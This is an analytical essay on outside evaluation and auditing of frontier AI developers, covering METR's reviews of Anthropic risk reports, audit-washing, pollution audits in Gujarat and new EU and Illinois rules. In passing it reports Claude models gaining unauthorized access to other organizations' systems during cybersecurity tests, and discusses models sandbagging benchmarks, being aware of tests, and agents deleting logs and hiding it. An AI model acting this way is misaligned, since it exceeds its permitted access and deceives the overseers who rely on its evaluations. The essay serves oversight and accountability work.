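Suppose outside testers evaluate 12 models and find serious problems in four. If the developers block those four reports and forbid the testers to mention them, readers will see eight reports with no serious problems, even though a third of the tested models had them. Readers also won't be able to tell that the other four models were tested. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private, which became known only because auditors told researchers.

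Developers don't suppress all criticism. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face reports were both published, though each contained facts that OpenAI would presumably have preferred to keep out of the news. But nobody can calculate from these reports how often companies block publication, because that requires the number of tests as well as the number of publications.

Even the published reports take some effort to count. METR's list of 15 leaves out its summaries for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although both are on its website. METR also says xAI has given it access and free use of its models, but the list contains no report on an xAI model. METR may have used the access for research or engineering, which it mentions as other purposes, or discussed the results elsewhere. Nothing suggests that xAI blocked a report, but outsiders would see no sign of a blocked report if a contract required METR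 to stay silent about it.

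## Do AI developers claim more than the outside tests support?

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. In the executive summary of their system card, Anthropic wrote that the risk from automated AI research was still low because the model remained well below the company's human researchers and its ability to speed up their work was in line with current trends. It added that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

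METR called its assessment preliminary and said it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and trends from earlier models, complemented by a small number of its own tests. If Anthropic's information had made the model look weaker than it was, METR's conclusion would probably have been wrong in the same direction. Calling this "external testing" gives readers the impression that METR reached its conclusion independently.

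"Consistent with" is also a weak phrase, as METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 shows. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement, but results from a test too easy to find a model's limit may also be consistent with a much larger improvement. METR preferred the on-trend reading partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

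The September sentence is a mild overclaim by the two-part test. It may well be accurate, but it leaves out where most of METR's evidence came from. Anthropic did print METR's summary in the same system card, so readers who went past the executive summary could find the limits. HireVue's press release went further, calling the audited use case representative although the auditor had declined to do so.

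Other system cards stay closer to the evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes METR's statement that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic itself warned readers not to draw conclusions about alignment from Apollo Research's tests.

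### A risk report that METR endorsed

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models and argues for that estimate at length. The reports make the company's claims easier to compare with an outsider's view, because METR can examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against their developer's intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials, and agreed. It had more access for this review than for any earlier evaluation, and Anthropic published the review with the report.

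The claim and the outside verdict match here, including the admission that some risk remained. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion covered future models within a specified scope, which is harder to check because nobody could yet test those models.

### METR's 2026 reviews

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

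Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey because the person who didn't answer may be the only one who disagreed with the rest.

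METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced the researchers, and that could be dangerous too.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. This evidence is narrower than Anthropic's claim, which covered every field. A lack of public reports also can't rule out automation that a company hasn't disclosed. METR reviewed only one section of the risk report, so its agreement doesn't extend to the rest.

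METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and prepared a second review to cover the changes. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across its behavior without Anthropic knowing. Several others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm.

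METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

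METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low affects how long the assurance lasts. If a model is safe because it is well aligned and well guarded, a stronger successor with the same training and safeguards might be safe too. But an assurance that rests on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe becomes less reliable as capabilities improve. Anthropic could accurately tell customers that METR agreed the risk was low, and many of them would draw the wrong conclusion about next year's models.

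The public version of the risk report also left out unfavorable examples about Anthropic's monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal report, and the examples led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of a monitor's failures can help someone evade it. But the company could have warned readers that the missing examples were unfavorable without revealing details.

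Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on the internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) had warned that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic acknowledged this concern in August, when it listed among the limitations of its risk report that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

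METR had much deeper access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 seven weeks after July 15 and cited METR in its reassurance about automated research. By then, METR had seen some company information and tested the model for ten business days. METR's later, better-informed view suggests that its preliminary findings were too limited to provide much support for that reassurance. It doesn't prove that the September card was wrong, because METR still considered the catastrophic risk low.

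### METR has not claimed to be an auditor

By 2024, people were confused about whether METR was an auditor or planned to become one. METR wrote on its website that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability.

Outside testing was rare at the time. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It seems to have had no special access for about a year afterwards, though many people in AI safety wrongly assumed it still did. Companies more often mentioned outside red-teaming, in which several experts typically spent about ten hours each with a model, while evaluation teams might spend thousands of hours developing a standard set of tests.

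The complaint that leading developers barely use outside evaluators is out of date for Anthropic and OpenAI. METR lists no evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2024, but it lists 11 since then that it produced in partnership with developers. Google and Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, more testing also gives companies more results to cite.

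An audit judges a system against criteria, but METR's pre-release tests mostly measure what a model can do. They have no pass mark, so a model can't "pass METR". A customer who reads "tested by METR" as "audited by METR" is relying on an assurance that METR never gave. This mistake is an example of the expectations gap if customers make it unprompted, and of audit-washing if a developer encourages it.

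The risk reports are closer to audits, because METR judges whether the evidence supports a specific claim. But Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She also thinks no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can also judge the investigators.

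In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more ambitious role for outside evaluators. He committed the company to giving evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point most weakens Amodei's comparison, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic could end METR's access. METR might still find serious problems, as it did in the risk reports. But Anthropic would be overclaiming if it told customers that METR supervised it as a regulator supervises a bank.

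### The argument that frontier testing is audit-washing

A critic could build the general charge from four premises:

1. Developers control much of what outsiders test, see and publish.
2. Developers cite the results in public to support claims about safety.
3. Those claims go further than the tests can support.
4. Regulators, customers or the public rely on the claims.

The evidence for developers' control over outside evaluations is strong. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Developers also cite outside results, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1.

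The evidence that AI developers claim more than outside tests support is mixed. Anthropic overstated how independent METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was, gave too little evidence for the conclusion of its February report, and left public readers with too favorable a view of its monitoring. But its pilot report matched METR's verdict, and several of its system cards stated the limits of METR's work. Only the Mythos 5.1 sentence is a clear case of using an outside test to claim too much. In the February case, the outside review exposed the lack of evidence.

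Nearly all of these examples also come from Anthropic, because it has invited METR to review its written arguments. A company that invites no such reviews could make bolder claims with less risk of an outsider contradicting them. Anthropic's record therefore can't show how often other developers exaggerate.

The least certain premise is that people rely on the outside tests. Some people misunderstood METR's role, which METR tried to correct, but their confusion doesn't show that a regulator dropped an inquiry or a customer skipped its own tests because METR had examined a model. The argument therefore establishes that developers can audit-wash and have sometimes overclaimed, but not that frontier testing in general is audit-washing.

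Gyges makes a stronger accusation, writing that the plan to embed METR is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The weaknesses Gyges identifies would make METR a poor substitute for a regulator, but they aren't evidence of Anthropic's motive. Amodei might overestimate what a small nonprofit can do.

### Do the defenses hold up?

Volunteering for an outside test doesn't make a company's later claims about the test accurate. HireVue, for example, volunteered for its audit. A company that gives outsiders more access than its rivals do still deserves some credit, and METR had no power to make Anthropic share an unredacted risk report. But a voluntary system also lets a company decline to take part when it expects a bad result.

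METR's refusal of payment is a better defense, because an evaluator that charges no fee has less reason to please a client than a consultancy does. But METR still depends on companies for access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from examining Anthropic if it had to follow accountants' independence rules.

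People also move between the two organizations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a forthcoming move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. An evaluator with friends and former colleagues at a company may judge it leniently. But former employees also know where to look for problems, and Benton was sharply critical, writing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. METR's reviews don't seem lenient, since METR twice told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate.

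Evaluators also publish the limits of their assessments. METR has repeatedly stated how little time, evidence or independence it had, which clears it of most of the charge but doesn't excuse a developer that cites the results without those limits. Many readers will see only an executive summary, and the one for Mythos 5.1 included METR's agreement but left out the word "preliminary". Publishing the limits also helps less when a company removes evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found informative in its November assessment of AI research.

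The remaining defense is that harsh criticism may discourage companies from giving access. METR's investigators admitted that this concern affected judgment calls in their Hugging Face report. Anthropic's conduct so far suggests the fear is exaggerated. After METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, the company let METR test Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and then gave it much deeper access to the company's research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's statement that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

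Outside scrutiny can also be useful to the company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare the records for METR.

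Anthropic has tolerated METR's criticism of its evidence and reasoning, but METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that concluded, shortly before a launch, that the risk was high.

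## What would take control of an audit away from the audited company?

Anthropic kept giving METR access after critical reviews, but no law required it to. Audited companies now decide who audits them, what the audit covers, how much access the auditor gets and whether the results are published. Rules could settle these matters instead, but few such rules bind AI developers yet. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, but each developer will still pick and pay its own auditor. The best evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from factories in India.

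### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new scheme for two years:

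1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably too little to cover all the required measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
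4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The repeat visits made cheating risky, because an auditor who invented five readings faced about a 67% chance that at least one would be re-measured.

Outside the scheme, auditors falsely reported compliance with the pollution limit 29% of the time, often by giving a figure just below it. The scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on plants in the scheme, so the improvement came from the terms of the work, not from hiring more honest firms.

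The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. That estimate depends partly on a few very high readings, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but usually did so, or cut off its power, when pollution exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly at plants that risked a severe penalty.

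Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say which helped most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

Gujarat made the main changes official in 2015. Its new guidelines required random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. 3ie, a funder of the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that the new rules also included a predetermined fee and expert re-checks.

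### What may not carry over to AI

The Gujarat scheme depended on a measurement that a second person could repeat. The auditor and the re-checker both took samples at the same outlet, by the same procedure, and compared them with a legal limit. But two evaluators who disagree about whether a frontier model is scheming may both be honest and competent, so a regulator couldn't safely base their pay on how closely they agree.

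Hiring audits are a better fit. A city could charge employers a fee, assign the auditors, and have a second firm recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. This would stop employers from shopping for a lenient auditor and catch many false calculations. It would not catch an employer that gave both firms the same misleading records, so the second firm would need to collect some data itself. Local Law 144 would still lack a pass mark, and Gujarat's results suggest that accurate reports do little unless a bad one has consequences.

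Frontier AI also has far fewer auditors to assign. The Gujarat experiment used 42 firms in its first year, while only a handful of organizations have tested unreleased frontier models. Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in financial auditing and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex work.

Central payment would also do little to make METR more independent of developers, because METR already refuses their money. METR still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records, so assigning it to a developer would help only if the developer also had to give it access.

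### Accreditation, oversight boards and shared funds

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors and creating a board to oversee them. One model is American financial auditing, where a nonprofit corporation set up under a 2002 law decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. A similar board for AI could read audits that companies never published and check whether an auditor had ever given a company a failing result.

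*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) argues that writing more standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and competing standards would let companies choose which rules to follow. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods. The board is still a proposal, and it would not necessarily stop a company from choosing its auditor.

Gujarat's experience is a warning against relying on accreditation alone. Before the experiment, the state already certified audit teams, re-certified them every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also decertify dishonest auditors. Nearly three in ten audit results were still false reports of compliance. Auditors had to show that they were qualified, but plants could still hire the ones that gave them good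 results.

Other proposals would change how evaluators are paid. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls on frontier developers to pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. An evaluator paid from this fund would have less to lose by criticizing any one developer. But the Forum represents the developers, so if it also picked the evaluators, the audited companies would be collectively choosing their own evaluators.

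*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money for audits, allocating it, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them as separate steps. The distinction matters because a company can keep its influence at any step. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, since it will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its new law. Legislators could have used the same charge to pay for the audits.

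### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what outside evaluators should get. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

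Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, such as helping with weapons or escaping human control, as part of a full assessment before its release. Appendix 3, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* copy of the code, entitles evaluators to:

- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards
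- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results
- enough time to design, run and analyze the tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most cases
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix bugs

Developers also may not store or analyze the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission. This makes it harder for them to train a model on the test or prepare flattering answers for the next test.

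"Adequate" and "appropriate" leave the developer considerable discretion. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which doesn't settle whether a particular test needs white-box access. In September 2026, METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, half the 20 in the code's example. This doesn't show a breach, because the example is not a fixed minimum and METR's work may not have been the evaluation that the code calls for.

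The first of the code's two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment or was on the market before the code came out. The developer must foresee no new kind of risk, find that the new model scores no higher on a set of light benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and know of nothing else that would make it more dangerous. This avoids a month of testing after a minor update. But the developer runs the comparison, so a model that sandbags on the light benchmarks, deliberately scoring low, could qualify and miss the outside tests designed to detect sandbagging. The exemption also lets the developer skip publishing a summary of its report on the model.

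Developers may also go ahead without outside evaluators if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers poor pay or awkward dates may attract no one and so qualify for it.

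Developers choose the evaluators, but the code requires the evaluators to be independent. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. It is unclear whether a firm that earns a third of its income from one developer, or a nonprofit that can't work without that developer's models, would qualify. In its *Call for participants* (June 2026), the EU AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require.

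### Standards and contracts written by evaluators

Evaluators can also agree on terms among themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, hosted the launch of the *AI Evaluator Forum*, a network of evaluation organizations that planned to release a common standard at the event. The standard, AEF-1, is voluntary and sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If every well-known evaluator insisted on it, a developer could not get looser terms by switching from one to another, but it could still hire an organization outside the network or invite nobody.

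The contract matters even when both sides want a thorough review. For reviews in which outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Access rights fixed in advance make it harder for the developer to restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying. But neither side can predict every record an investigation will need. In METR's Hugging Face investigation, for example, the first 285 transcripts proved too few. A good contract would therefore let the evaluator request more evidence and have someone other than the developer settle disputes.

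### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a public product without asking its maker decide for themselves what to test and publish. But companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to provoke dangerous answers or get around safeguards. A company can close a researcher's account or threaten a lawsuit, and it may not be able to tell the researcher from a criminal.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers protect good-faith research with two commitments: a legal one not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them, and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because lawsuits are rare but losing an account can end a project overnight. However, a company can withdraw voluntary promises or decide that a critical study was not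 in good faith. A law that had an outside judge decide what counts as good faith would protect researchers better.

Safe harbors would help outsiders check claims about products on sale. A researcher could send a résumé screener pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or test whether a chatbot refuses the requests its maker says it refuses. But such testing wouldn't give them access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, hidden reasoning or the company's internal records of incidents. It also can't show how a recruiter weighs the screener's score against an interview.

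### Registers and fixed formats

New York's audits were hard to find, and new reports often overwrote old ones. Gerchick and colleagues' experience supports requiring a public register, a fixed format and permanent copies of old versions. These remain proposals in New York. A fixed format would include figures that employers can now leave out, such as how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected.

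A register works best if each entry appears before the results. Medical researchers commonly register trials before enrolling patients, so that others can notice when a trial's results are never published. If AI developers had to register every outside test at the start, readers could count the reports that never appeared. A developer that needed to keep a model secret could delay the public entry until the model's release. The register would not show why a report was missing, but a regulator or journalist would know which company to ask.

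### METR's proposal on loss of control

A register counts reports but doesn't make them informative. METR's 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, sets out what evidence developers should produce with METR and share with the public. METR divides it into three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment
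- **Control:** whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- **Research:** how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company

Suppose a developer notices its agents deleting logs and trains them to stop, and the number of incidents falls. The agents may have become more honest, or they may have learned to delete logs only when nobody will notice. An outsider can't tell which from the latest incident count alone, but has a better chance if they can also see what the developer trained against and what its models did before the training.

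The proposal would expand the scope from a model about to go on sale to everything the developer does with AI internally. It would also reduce the developer's control over publication, because the public would get evidence as well as METR's verdict. But the proposal is voluntary, and METR would be the developers' partner in the work it recommends. Outside evaluations have moved somewhat towards such terms. METR said that its Frontier Risk Report involved more editorial independence than earlier ones, and it wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments. It can also afford to keep refusing developers' money, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

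### What Illinois will require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, divides control as follows:

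| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The developer, but the auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | The developer, which may not make the fee depend on the result |
| Scope | The legislature, which limits the audit to compliance with Section 10 of the act |
| Access | The auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary", under security rules that the developer may impose |
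| Release of the report | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state |

The ban on results-based fees stops companies from paying auditors more for a favorable result. But the incentive that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat remains, because an auditor knows that the client can hire someone else next year.

The audit in Illinois's AI safety act covers only the developer's obligations under Section 10, which concern its safety framework, its reports on new models and its public statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not cover it. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

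Developers also write much of what the auditor will check. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles ten matters, such as deciding when a model is dangerous and securing it against theft, and then comply with that framework. Suppose a developer promises to spend two days testing whether each model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can check that the tests took place, but the act doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether two days is enough or to test a model. Google's privacy assessment had a similar weakness, since it measured Google against the company's own goals.

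The access terms are stronger. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, access that METR has so far received only by agreement. But the developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict how they take notes or copy documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. An auditor without notes would have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputed.

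Few people will see the full report. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, since another section exempts any the state holds from public records requests, but the audit rules don't require developers to provide them. The rules also don't explicitly give the auditor a right to tell readers that a redaction removed the basis for a conclusion, which METR was able to do in its November assessment of Anthropic.

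Two other provisions could be more useful against audit-washing. The state will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file the required disclosure, so outsiders will know that those companies owe an audit and could notice if a report is missing. Outsiders usually can't do this in New York, because employers decide privately whether the bias-audit law applies to them. A developer could still stay off the list by not filing, but the state agency that keeps the list could impose a penalty of $1,000 a day.

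The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. A developer that exaggerated what an audit had found could face a penalty. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the ban is narrower than the two-part test, which ignores intent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

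### Other laws and a federal draft

New York and California came close to requiring audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates pushed for the requirement in both states, but it did not survive in either law. As of early December 2026, the rules stand as follows:

| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Signatories agree to it, with two exemptions |
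| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Outsiders can compare a published framework with what the company later does, but they have no right to inspect the company. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can also sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. That protection matters for audits because an employee may know which documents the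 auditor never saw.

The SAFE AI Act would take more control away from developers than any of the enacted laws. Evaluators who worked for the government would not depend on the developer for fees or an invitation, so they would be much closer to the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison than METR is under its arrangement with Anthropic. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment.

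A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits. Under SB 315, the state can let developers follow designated federal rules instead, if those rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. It is unclear whether government evaluators would count as independent third parties.

### Costs and objections

Security is the developers' best reason for wanting a say in who audits them. A company that must accept a randomly assigned auditor can't turn away one with careless staff or weak computer systems. A regulator could address this concern by vetting a pool of auditors and letting the developer reject one for a stated security reason, which the regulator would review.

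The shortage of auditors is harder to fix quickly. When Illinois passed its law, the 2028 start date left about a year and a half to train people and develop methods. Governments face the same shortage. The experts who led the EU code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and change its hiring rules, citing UK AISI's higher pay and faster recruitment. If governments and private auditors hire from the same small group, a mandate may at first move evaluators between employers without adding many.

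The shortage of qualified evaluators makes capture more likely. An evaluator that spends years inside one company may come to share its assumptions, and its staff may hope for jobs there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't prevent false reports, because the next auditor still needed the plant's business. Government evaluators don't need a company's business, but they can come under political pressure, especially if their government wants its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals.

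Cost is a weaker objection. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing pollution. Nobody can calculate this for frontier AI, because the benefit would be a lower chance of disasters that have not happened. But even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers only 1% of a year's revenue.

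Mandates can also turn audits into checklists. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but evaluators have no settled method for judging whether a frontier model is safe. An auditor might find it easiest to confirm that a framework has all ten required parts. New York's mandate is a worse case, because an employer with little data can satisfy it with an audit based on random scores.

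A fixed formula is useful in hiring audits because it stops a company from searching for a fairness measure that its tool happens to pass. For frontier models, though, a fixed set of tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. Rules about who appoints the evaluator, what the evaluator may see and who can block the report don't go out of date in that way, and they leave the choice of tests to the evaluator.
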